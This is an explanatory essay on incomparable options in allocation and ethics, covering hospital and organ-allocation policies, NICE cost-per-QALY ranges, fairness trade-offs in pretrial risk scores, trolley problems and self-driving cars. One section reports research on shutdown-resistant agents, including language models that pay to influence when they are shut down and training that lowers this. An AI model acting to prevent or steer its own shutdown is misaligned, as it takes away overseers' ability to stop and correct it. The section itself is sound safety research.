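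The policy also makes present choices depend on past ones. Suppose two hospitals must each choose between B and a patient who scores 7.8 and 4. The first hospital turned this patient down yesterday, when the benefit score was 8, so it must now choose B. The second has never seen the patient and may choose either. The patient has the same claim at both hospitals, but has no chance of treatment at the first because of its earlier decision. This is defensible, because B's claim is no weaker, but the first hospital should record the reason and be ready to explain it.

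### Treating like cases alike

Remembering rejected options doesn't prevent a similar loss across different patients. In the earlier example, a hospital picks A over B on Monday and an identical B over A+ on Tuesday. The two patients it treats have combined scores of 13 for benefit and 12 for urgency. The opposite choice on both days would have raised the benefit score to 13.2 and left urgency at 12. Each choice was permissible, but together they are dominated by the opposite pair, which was also permissible. The policy allows Tuesday's choice because B is not worse than anyone the hospital turned down.

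Holding a new lottery for each slot gives similar patients the same chance but not always the same result. With fair coins, two identical pairs of patients get different results half the time, and the dominated combination of A on Monday and B on Tuesday comes up a quarter of the time. A hospital might accept this if it thinks it owes patients with incomparable claims only an equal chance.

Following precedent makes the hospital's choices more consistent. Once it has chosen B over A, it can require that some weight on benefit support both that choice and every later one. Software can check this before anyone confirms a decision. The rule would prevent both the Monday and Tuesday loss and the original money pump, because no single weight supports all the choices in either case. Its weakness, like that of Chang's commitments, is that one careless decision can affect many later patients. Wards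 also have to share one record, or two of them could set conflicting precedents.

If the hospital instead chooses a policy once, such as equal weights, it applies the same rule to every patient, whatever order they arrive in. The liver allocation rules that Wang describes work this way. The drawback, as before, is that the policy favours the same kind of patient every time.

The hospital could reduce this drawback by drawing a weight at random from its range once a year and applying it to everyone. Each year, patients like A would have a 14% chance of ranking ahead of patients like B, and the hospital would treat like cases alike within that year. But a single draw would decide a great many cases.

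A policy chosen once is usually the best of these methods for decisions that recur often, because people can examine it before it affects anyone. Precedent is more useful when cases vary so much that nobody can write an adequate policy in advance.

### A coin toss between incomparable outcomes

A loss like the one on Monday and Tuesday can also occur in a single risky choice. Suppose the hospital must choose one of two schedules before a coin toss decides which patient gets the slot. Under Schedule 1, the hospital treats A on heads and B on tails. Under Schedule 2, it treats B on heads and A on tails, and uses a slightly better drug that adds 0.2 to the treated patient's benefit score.

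| Schedule | Heads | Tails | Expected total, weight 0.4 on benefit | Expected total, weight 0.6 on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (8 and 4) | B (5 and 8) | 6.20 | 6.30 |
| 2 | B+ (5.2 and 8) | A+ (8.2 and 4) | 6.28 | 6.42 |

On heads, Schedule 1 leads to A and Schedule 2 leads to B+. On tails, Schedule 1 leads to B and Schedule 2 leads to A+. In each case the two outcomes are incomparable, so the hospital cannot say that Schedule 2 turned out better, even though Schedule 2 has the higher expected total at every weight in the range.

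The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced this puzzle, now known as "opaque sweetening", and argues in *Take the sugar* (2010) for choosing the improved prospect. In the hospital's version, both schedules give each patient the same prospect, a 50% chance of treatment, except that Schedule 2 comes with a better drug. That is a reason to choose Schedule 2, and there seems to be no reason against it.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield and others defend the opposing view that either schedule is permissible. The hospital already knows that, whichever way the coin lands, it will then have no reason to prefer the result of Schedule 2, so it seems odd to insist on that preference beforehand. On this view, an option is permissible if it is certain not to turn out worse than the alternative, and Schedule 1 meets that standard.

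The disagreement is about whether to compare prospects as a whole or outcome by outcome. Both approaches are appealing, but they can't both be right if A and B are incomparable. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops a further impossibility result, that no decision theory for such cases can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints. Accepting completeness avoids the puzzle, because with a single weight, one schedule would turn out better on heads or on tails.

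A system that computes expected values can easily follow Hare's view by averaging each value separately and then comparing the averages. Schedule 1 averages 6.5 for benefit and 6 for urgency, and Schedule 2 averages 6.7 and 6, so Schedule 2 dominates even without a weight range. The opposing view requires the system to compare the outcomes case by case instead of averaging them. The system would then report that neither schedule is ruled out.

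That also requires the system to know what each option would lead to in the *same* circumstances, as well as how likely each result is. This is simple with a coin toss but hard in medicine, where nobody can observe how one patient would have fared under two treatments at the same time.

Repetition strengthens the case for Hare's view. Suppose the hospital faces this choice 1,000 times, with a new coin toss each time. Always using Schedule 2 has about a 98% chance of giving its patients higher combined scores, at every weight in the range, than always using Schedule 1. In a single choice, Schedule 1 was permissible because its outcome was certain not to be worse. That certainty is lost when the choice is repeated, so the same principle does not support always using Schedule 1. A system that makes many such decisions should therefore compare average scores, even if its designers find the opposing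 view persuasive for a one-off choice.

### Incomplete preferences in shutdown proposals

Some AI safety researchers want to deliberately give agents incomplete preferences. An agent that ranks every outcome will usually prefer either a longer or a shorter run, which gives it a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length and to choose randomly between different lengths, however much better one run is. (A and B are different, since a large enough improvement to one of them would make it the preferred option.) In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) did this by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hiding the agent's earlier choices from it. In small grid puzzles not seen in training, the agents' share of the reward available for their chosen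 length was 11% or 18% larger than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the algorithm. The researchers also gave language models a new kind of task, in which a model could pay to influence when it was shut down. According to a summary of the paper, the training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much performance. If pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, the agent should press it only half the time, however much more it could achieve in the longer run. Thornley argues that the agents can still be useful, because under uncertainty they would pursue their goals as if they could not affect the chance of shutdown. For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues rely on strict priority for the instruction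 rather than on incomplete preferences. The agent can then prefer a longer run until someone tells it to stop, which avoids the loss of performance that Thorstad describes. But the agent has to learn that whether shutdown is desirable depends on the instruction, and they concede that this is hard to learn from preference data. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where such training fails, since choosing randomly between run lengths is simpler to teach than respect for what people want.

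## What "incomparable" has to mean in medicine and criminal justice

Suppose three automated systems each report that two options are incomparable. The first ranks candidates for a donated lung, which surgeons have to transplant within hours. The second compares two programmes that a health service could fund next year. The third advises a judge on whether to detain someone before trial. "Incomparable" has the same mathematical meaning in all three cases, but it doesn't settle what to do next. The people who use the system first have to answer five questions.

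- **Values:** What does the system score, and on what scales?
- **Weights:** Which weightings of those values are acceptable?
- **Default:** What happens to the people affected while the question is open?
- **Decider:** Who settles it?
- **Deadline:** How soon?

The answers about values and weights determine which pairs are incomparable. How that result affects people depends on what happens by default, who decides and by when.

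### Choosing a liver policy and allocating a liver

A donated liver can go to a very sick patient far away or to a less sick patient nearby. Sharing livers over longer distances helps the sickest patients and reduces regional differences, but the journeys cost more and can damage the organ. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues ran the simulations behind Wang's liver example, using US patient and donor records from 2010 and 2011. They tried seven kinds of policy with many settings and averaged 20 runs for each version.

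One kind of policy first offers the liver to the most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles. It then ranks everyone else by a single number:

score = MELD − λ × distance

MELD is a standard measure of how sick a liver patient is, and λ is the number of points a patient loses per mile. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 35 and is 800 miles away, while another has a score of 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.005, the sicker patient leads 31 to 29.5. If λ is 0.01, the nearer patient leads 29 to 27.

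For each policy, the researchers recorded outcomes including the number of deaths, the distance livers travelled, and how much the typical severity of illness at transplant varied between regions. The policies that no other policy dominates form a frontier, where improving one outcome means making another worse. The researchers left the choice among these policies to policymakers.

The study therefore has two levels, choosing a rule and applying it, and Wang calls the choice among rules a second-order question. Two policies on the frontier can be incomparable, and policymakers can take months to discuss them, but the one they pick ranks every pair of patients, so hospitals applying it need not treat any two patients as incomparable.

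This division suits organ allocation well, because organs can't wait and patients in similar positions should get similar treatment. But with λ at 0.007, the two patients score 29.4 and 29.3, and that gap of 0.1 decides the case as firmly as a gap of 20 would. The patient who loses should at least be able to find out that another policy on the frontier would have reversed the order.

A rule for individual cases can also contain a default. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes giving a liver to whoever would benefit most, with two restrictions. The system acts on a predicted difference in benefit only if the prediction is certain enough, and it never passes over someone at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. The default in close cases is therefore to protect the sickest patient. Criminal justice would need a different default,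 because this one depends on medical urgency.

### How the lung weights were set

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US allocation system, decided in 2018 to switch the allocation of every organ to a framework called continuous distribution. The older rules sort candidates into classes, for example by age group and distance, and offer the organ to one class after another. Continuous distribution instead gives each candidate a composite score, which is a weighted sum. Lung allocation switched first, in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

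| What earns points | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Long expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 when registered | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5% | 4.72% |
| Being close to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |

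*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes how OPTN's lung committee arrived at the original 10% weight for distance. The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights and simulated each one 20 times, using historical data on 3,326 lungs and 6,546 candidates. They then fitted simple formulas that predicted outcomes from the weights. With these formulas, they could choose a goal, such as the fewest waiting-list deaths for a given limit on travel distance, and find in seconds the weights that would best achieve it. Committee members could then argue about deaths and distances, which they understood, rather than about how many points to deduct per mile.

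On the resulting curve, deaths on the waiting list fell as lungs travelled further, but the gains shrank once the weight on distance dropped to about 10%. The committee chose 10%, at which the median lung travelled about 175 nautical miles.

The calculation still depended on a value judgement. The committee had asked for equal weights on survival with and without a transplant, and the researchers had fixed the weight for children at 20%. "Diminishing returns" also doesn't establish how many extra miles are worth one life. Where a smooth curve seems to bend depends partly on how the axes are scaled, although Papalexopoulos and colleagues also found a bend near 10% for transport cost and for the share of organs flown.

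Their simulations projected 62 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, a drop of about 20%. A separate simulation by the national transplant registry projected 87 fewer, a drop of 40%. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports early evidence from real patients of more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

### A new distance scale that reversed some rankings

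In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in lung offers that skipped the official ranking. The rise coincided with the introduction of the composite score. OPTN responded by raising the weight on distance to 15%, hoping that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the ranking easier to follow. It also replaced the scale that turns distance into points.

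The published formulas show how this can affect two candidates. Suppose one is 850 nautical miles from the donor hospital and is expected to live 150 days of the next year without a transplant. The other is 40 miles away and is expected to live 250 days. They have equal points for everything else.

| Points for | Distant candidate, 2023 rule | Nearby candidate, 2023 rule | Distant candidate, 2026 rule | Nearby candidate, 2026 rule |
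|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 5.9 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Distance | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Total | **13.5** | 11.8 | 11.6 | **16.5** |

The sicker, more distant candidate ranks first under the old rule and second under the new one. The nearby candidate's lead on distance grew from 2.4 points to 8.8, although the weight on distance rose by only half. Most of that increase came from the new scale, which gives a candidate at 850 miles 40% of the available distance points, compared with 76% under the old scale.

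The distant candidate would still have been narrowly ahead with the new weights on the old scale, but the nearby candidate would have been ahead on the new scale even at the old weight of 10%. Any weight from 10% to 15% would therefore put the distant candidate first on the old scale and the nearby candidate first on the new one. The two are incomparable only if OPTN regards both scales as acceptable, so a designer who asks people only about weights would miss the disagreement.

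How a system measures urgency can matter just as much. Researchers tested replacing the six urgency categories now used for heart transplants with a score based on laboratory results and life-support devices. The score moved 67% of recipients down the ranking, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026). The candidates it ranked first were sicker, with a six-week death rate without a transplant of 15.7%, compared with 11.2% for those the current system ranks first.

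### Who changed the weights, and for how long

According to the minutes of the November 2025 board meeting (OPTN, 2025), every member of the lung committee was uncomfortable with changing the score, partly because out-of-sequence offers were already falling towards their earlier level. The committee still voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a 15% weight and the new scale would be the most responsible option if the board had to act immediately. Its modelling had linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. The board approved the change by 30 votes to 2.

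Patients and transplant professionals objected in OPTN's public consultation. The New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium complained that the board had acted without a formal recommendation from the committee, and that nobody had published evidence that the old weights caused the out-of-sequence offers. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because a correlation with the 2023 policy doesn't show that the weight on distance caused those offers. The other complaint leaves out the committee's conditional vote. Some patients may also lose more than others. In a modelling study reported by RT Magazine, hard-to-match candidates, such as those with blood type O, lost more priority under policies that emphasise distance.

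OPTN had to open the emergency rule to public comment within six months of its taking effect, and the rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it. The comment period closed on July 3, 2026. In late 2026, lungs are still allocated under the 15% weight, which will lapse around May 2027 if the board does nothing.

Livers and kidneys have not moved to continuous distribution. Since February 2020, OPTN has allocated livers using concentric circles around the donor hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* notes that critics object to this system because it ignores population density. A circle around Philadelphia contains far more people than one of the same size around Salt Lake City. Work on a composite score for kidneys stopped in July 2025, according to OPTN committee notes (2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains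 that the agency ordered a pause in developing continuous distribution until OPTN has dealt with out-of-sequence offers. The OPTN news that HRSA lists up to November 2026 announces no restart.

### The quality-adjusted life-year as an exchange rate

Health services also have to compare treatments for different diseases, usually with months to decide. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at a quality of 0.5 counts as half. The quality scores come from surveys of the public, and they set an official rate for trading length of life against quality of life.

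NICE uses a second exchange rate between QALYs and money. Its standard range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. The previous range was £20,000 to £30,000, and the UK government announced the increase in December 2025 as part of an agreement with the United States on medicine prices.

Suppose two programmes each cost £1.2 million more than current care. NICE would discount future years, but this example doesn't, to keep the arithmetic simple.

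| Programme | Effect | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 10 people live five more years at a quality of 0.8 | 40 | £30,000 |
| Better life | 50 people's quality of life rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for ten years | 50 | £24,000 |

NICE would normally judge each programme against the range rather than against the other programme. "Better life" costs less than £25,000 per QALY, so it would usually pass. "Longer life" falls inside the range, where a committee considers how certain the evidence is and whether the QALY leaves out any benefits. The range therefore works somewhat like a weight range. A programme costing £24,000 per QALY is worth its cost at every rate in the range, one costing £30,000 at only some rates, and one costing £40,000 at none. But NICE does not describe all the rates as equally acceptable, and the committee still has to reach a decision.

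A partial ordering could also leave open the QALY's exchange rate between quality and length of life. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether the improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth 0.1, and would accept anything from 0.07 to 0.12. "Better life" then provides between 35 and 60 QALYs instead of exactly 50. "Longer life" provides 40, so neither programme is better across the whole range.

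NICE also weighs severity, multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for people with the most severe conditions. If the patients in "Longer life" qualified for the lower multiplier, their 40 QALYs would count as 48, still short of 50. With the higher one, they would count as 68. A partial ordering could accept the whole range of multipliers and leave the programmes unranked, but somebody would still have to decide how to spend the money.

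Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems about populations also apply to the QALY. But most of NICE's work concerns existing patients, as does the hospital's choice between candidates, so the doubts about particular quality scores are more relevant.

The best argument for a single rate is that leaving a comparison unresolved always harms someone. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of additional spending. If that is still roughly right, a treatment that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces more than twice as much health as it provides. The patients who lose out are hard to identify, so a committee that decides each unranked case on sympathy could easily neglect them. NICE should therefore keep a published rate as the default and report when an acceptable change in the quality scores would reverse the result.

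The NHS often does not routinely fund a new drug until NICE has finished appraising it, so delay favours existing treatments. For some promising drugs with uncertain evidence, NICE can recommend temporary funding while researchers collect more data. That helps when people don't know how well a drug works, but not when they disagree about value, as they do between "Longer life" and "Better life".

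### Two fairness results about risk scores

Courts in many parts of the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Eckersley describes these tools as trading risk to society against the harm that imprisonment does to defendants and their families. The tools also raise a conflict over fairness between groups.

Suppose a tool labels some defendants in two groups of 100 "high risk". If everyone were released, police would rearrest 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2.

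| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would be rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| High risk, would not be rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not high risk, would be rearrested | 20 | 8 |
| Not high risk, would not be rearrested | 30 | 72 |

In both groups, the label is right for 60% of the people who receive it, and the tool misses 40% of the people who would be rearrested. But among people who would not be rearrested, it wrongly labels 20 of 50 in Group 1 (40%) and 8 of 80 in Group 2 (10%).

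Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this is unavoidable. If *p* is a group's rearrest rate, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are right, and *m* is the share of future rearrests that the tool misses, then:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless every "high risk" label is correct. The tool could cut Group 1's false positives from 20 to 5, giving both groups a false-positive rate of 10%. But with the same 30 correct labels, "high risk" would then be right 86% of the time in Group 1 and 60% in Group 2.

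Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about three requirements for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% are rearrested. People who would be rearrested should have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and people who would not be should have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.

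Calibration makes a group's average score equal its rearrest rate:

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*

For Group 1, where *p* is 0.5, this gives *y* = 1 − *x*. For Group 2, where *p* is 0.2, it gives *y* = 1 − 4*x*. Both equations hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. The three requirements are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rearrest rate.

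These theorems concern the choice of a tool. Two tools that meet different fairness requirements may be incomparable, like two liver policies on the frontier, and a legislature or court system can choose between them in public. Whether releasing and detaining a particular defendant are incomparable depends on how that person's liberty compares with other people's safety, which the theorems do not address.

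They also take the outcome being predicted as given. Rearrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so Group 1's higher rate may partly reflect heavier policing, and no choice of fairness requirement would correct for that.

### What an open result should trigger in court

To see when a single case would be open, suppose detention lasts 30 days and the only question is whether the defendant would commit a violent offence in that time. If the probability is *p*, courts must impose 30/*p* days of detention, on average, to prevent one offence. Suppose also that people disagree about how many days of detention are worth imposing to prevent one offence, with accepted figures ranging from 300 to 1,000.

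| Estimated risk | Days of detention per offence prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,500 | Release is better |
| 5% | 600 | Incomparable |
| 15% | 200 | Detention is better |

Cases are open when the risk is between 3% and 10%. A tool with a single cut-off at 6% would settle all of them, and it would imply that preventing one violent offence is worth exactly 500 days of detention. The people who set the cut-off may never have considered that figure.

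For these open cases, criminal law has a default that medicine lacks. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court described liberty as the norm and detention before trial as a carefully limited exception. A federal judge needs clear and convincing evidence to detain someone as dangerous. If detention is not better than release across the acceptable range, the government has not made its case, and the defendant should go free, with conditions such as supervision where they would help. Because this default comes from the burden of proof, a court can apply it without deciding how many days of detention an offence is worth. The default is not universal, since federal law presumes detention for some serious charges.

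A hearing is the obvious alternative, but its effect depends on what happens to the defendant during the wait. In federal cases, the government can usually obtain a delay of up to three days and the defence up to five, not counting weekends and holidays, and the defendant stays in custody meanwhile. A rule that "incomparable" triggers a hearing can therefore mean detention by default, and someone can lose a job after a few days in jail. A court that wants to uphold the presumption of release should release people in these cases until the hearing, or hold the hearing within a day or so.

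A result of "detention is better" should not lead to automatic detention either. The table assumes that the estimated risk is accurate and that detention does not affect later offending, and a defendant should be able to challenge both assumptions.

### Where the discretion goes

The main objection to open results is that the hardest cases then go to people whose reasoning nobody sees. Under a published cut-off, two defendants with the same score get the same result, but two judges may decide their cases differently.

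Kentucky's experience supports this worry. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law only slightly increased releases and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A presumption of release for incomparable cases could erode in the same way.

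Defenders of open results reply that a single score involves the same discretion, exercised earlier by whoever chose the weights, scales and cut-off. The lung score's weights were public, for example, but someone who read only that the weight on distance had risen from 10% to 15% would not have guessed that a new scale could more than triple a nearby candidate's advantage. Dickerson and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models that choose between kidney patients, because a model that always gives the same answer can make one defensible option look like the only one.

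Even with a single score, people other than its designers still use discretion. The lung ranking gave every candidate an exact place, but transplant organisations did not always follow it when making offers. Calling more candidates incomparable would probably have made that problem worse, because the organisations would have had more decisions to make in the same few hours.

For organs, then, a complete ranking of patients is better, provided that the policy behind it stays open to challenge. Pretrial detention is different because a court can hold a hearing, the law supplies a default, and the number of open cases may be manageable. An "incomparable" label also gives auditors a list of the cases where the judge's own view decided the outcome, which a cut-off doesn't. They can count how often each judge detained someone in those cases and compare the rates for Black and white defendants.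 If a court won't record the label and the judge's reasons, the objection succeeds, and a published cut-off would provide more accountability.

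## Driving and trolley-style dilemmas

A car heading for a collision may have less than two seconds to act, while transplant teams have hours to place an organ and courts can often hold a hearing within days. Discussions of how the car should choose often turn to the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think that pulling the switch is acceptable and pushing the man is not, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved.

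### The trolley problem as a partial ordering

Since the numbers of deaths are the same in both versions, an ordering that separates them has to consider how the deaths come about.

| Option | Deaths | People the bystander kills | People the bystander uses as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the switch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Push the man | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third column reflects the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The last column reflects the fact that the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five.

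Under Pareto dominance, doing nothing is incomparable with both pulling the switch and pushing the man, because it leads to more deaths but no killing. If all three options were available, pulling the switch would dominate pushing the man, since it involves the same number of deaths and killings but uses nobody as a means.

Further judgements can rank more pairs of options. Suppose someone thinks that killing one person is as bad as allowing between two and four deaths. Pulling the switch is then better than doing nothing, because the killing counts as at most four deaths, fewer than the five that doing nothing would allow. If the range runs from two to ten, the options are incomparable. Someone who gives strict priority to not killing will rank doing nothing first, however many people are on the main track. Whether a partial ordering leaves the trolley problem open therefore depends on how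 much weight the distinction between killing and letting die can reasonably have.

In Foot's original version, the trolley driver kills five people by staying on course and one by turning. Turning involves fewer deaths and fewer killings, so it dominates staying on course. A self-driving car is more like the driver than a bystander, because the car hits someone whichever way it goes. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore gives little reason for it to stay on course. Other considerations can still conflict, for example if the one person is on the pavement and has no part in the traffic.

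*Impossibility and Uncertainty in AI*, a sicpers.info blog post about Eckersley's proposal, points out that when the options are incomparable, nobody can say which outcome is better, yet someone must still decide. A car that reports "incomparable" and does nothing else still takes one of the options, which is to stay on course. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car reaches a person 25 metres ahead in 1.7 seconds, which is too little time to consult a passenger, so its designers have to settle on a tie-breaking rule in advance.

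### Taurek's coin and the greater number

Some philosophers doubt that outcomes can be ranked even by the number of deaths. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance.

In one of his arguments, Taurek supposes that the one person, David, owns the drug. If told that five deaths would be worse than one, David could reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the others could say the same about theirs. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug. He also thinks a friend of David's who owned the drug could give it to David, which would be hard to explain if the badness of five deaths created a duty to save the five.

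A partial ordering can express part of this view by treating each person's survival as a separate value. One outcome is then better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Saving David is worse for the five, and saving the five is worse for David, so neither outcome is better. The same holds if there are fifty people instead of five.

Saving the five and saving David aren't equally good either. Suppose the drug could save a sixth stranger along with the five. Saving all six is better than saving only five of them, so if saving the five and saving David were equally good, saving the six would be better than saving David, which Taurek would not accept. Taurek mentions a similar problem in a footnote, a choice between saving A, saving both A and B, and saving C, but leaves it aside as a complication. Person-by-person dominance ranks saving A and B above saving A alone,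 and leaves saving C incomparable with both.

This ordering leaves far too much unranked. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, starts from a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. On Taurek's premises, the second stranger may save his own arm instead of the first stranger's life, and we ought to do whatever he ought to do. It follows that we have no duty to save the life rather than the arm, which is very hard to believe. The second premise is the obvious weak point, since only the stranger would lose an arm by saving the life.

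*Save the Five* tries to persuade people who share Taurek's doubts, using only the premise that we should improve a person's chance of survival if doing so affects nobody else. Suppose a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a large one. A rescuer who doesn't know who is where can send a ship to only one island. Sending it to the large island gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue, compared with one in six for the small island.

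Now suppose the rescuer could choose separately for each person between those two chances. There are 2⁶, or 64, combinations. If a combination gives someone the lower chance, the rescuer can raise that person's chance without changing anyone else's. The only combination that can't be improved this way gives everyone the higher chance, and it has the same result as sending the ship to the large island.

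A follower of Taurek can reply that the duty disappears once the rescuer knows who is on the small island. *Save the Five* asks what the rescuer would have to learn. A name or a place in an alphabetical list seems too trivial to cancel a duty to save five people. Detailed knowledge of their lives might be enough, but rescuers of strangers rarely have it.

This argument is especially strong for cars, because engineers write the rule before anyone knows who the victims will be. It is weaker if people's chances of being in the larger group differ. Someone who usually walks alone is more likely to be the one than among the five, so a rule that favours larger groups could lower that person's chance of survival. Lawlor takes a middle position in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, arguing that numbers matter but need not always decide the case. A partial ordering could express this by leaving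 saving one and saving two unranked, while ranking saving fifty above saving one.

### Can every choice be wrong?

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses to choose, both will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* notes that Sophie seems to have an equally strong reason to save each child, and that some philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

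The small improvement test suggests that the two outcomes are not equally good, even though the same moral principle supports saving each child equally strongly. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would decide the choice. But the choice would be no easier if the guard offered to give one child an extra piece of bread if that child lived.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues in the book *Moral Dilemmas* (1988) that genuine dilemmas exist. He defines these as situations in which there is a moral requirement to do each of two things, the person can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity* reports that he finds symmetrical cases the most compelling and thinks only some dilemmas have a solution.

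Critics argue that such dilemmas lead to a contradiction. Suppose Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter. If she ought to save each, it seems she ought to save both. But if "ought" implies "can", she must be able to save both, and she isn't. Defenders of dilemmas have to reject one of these steps. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the step from "each" to "both", while Sinnott-Armstrong denies that "ought" strictly entails "can". Critics instead say that Sophie is required only to save one child or the other, and that she does so whichever child she saves.

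Defenders also argue that two unmet requirements best explain why remorse, an apology or compensation is appropriate after either choice, according to an encyclopedia.com article also called *Moral Dilemmas*. This is suggestive, but a careful driver who hits a child without doing anything wrong may also feel terrible and want to make amends.

Incomparability does not by itself make every choice wrong. Lisbon and Barcelona may be incomparable as holiday destinations, but nobody does wrong by visiting either. In a moral dilemma, each choice must also break a moral requirement. Even then, incomparability means only that neither requirement is stronger. Sinnott-Armstrong and his critics disagree about whether it is wrong to break one requirement when the alternative was to break the other. Sen's view that choosing any maximal option can be reasonable allows Sophie to choose either child.

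For a carmaker, the disagreement has little effect on which way the car should turn, since a claim that both options are wrong favours neither. It has more effect on what the company owes the victim afterwards, because if both options wrong someone, explaining that the software followed a reasonable rule is not enough.

### What the Moral Machine recorded

The largest survey of trolley-style choices was the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers launched in 2016. It showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car and asked which the car should choose. The outcomes differed in features such as the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest overall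 preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they did not represent their countries' populations.

Visitors had to pick one of the two accidents. They could not answer that neither was better, ask for a coin toss or say that a feature should not count. This can make a minority's preference look like a general one. Suppose 80% of visitors think sex should be irrelevant and choose at random between a man and a woman, while 20% always save the woman. The woman then survives in 60% of the answers.

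In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, and people overwhelmingly chose it for features such as sex, age and status. The original answers, given without that option, were therefore poor evidence that people wanted cars to discriminate. But choosing equal treatment doesn't show that people found the outcomes incomparable, because someone can support it as a policy for other reasons.

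As in the earlier example of the two kidneys, people's separate choices also can't reveal a preference about the overall pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si mention that people may want a rule for trolley cases not to harm protected groups disproportionately, which they can't express by answering a question about a single accident.

### How a car's planner chooses

A planner doesn't usually recognise a dilemma as a special event. Many times a second, it picks the trajectory with the lowest cost, usually a weighted sum of penalties, as described earlier. Driving benchmarks often work in the same way. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, point out that nuPlan, NAVSIM and CommonRoad, which researchers use to test planners, all combine several objectives into one figure. (This Chang is Kevin Chang, not Ruth Chang.)

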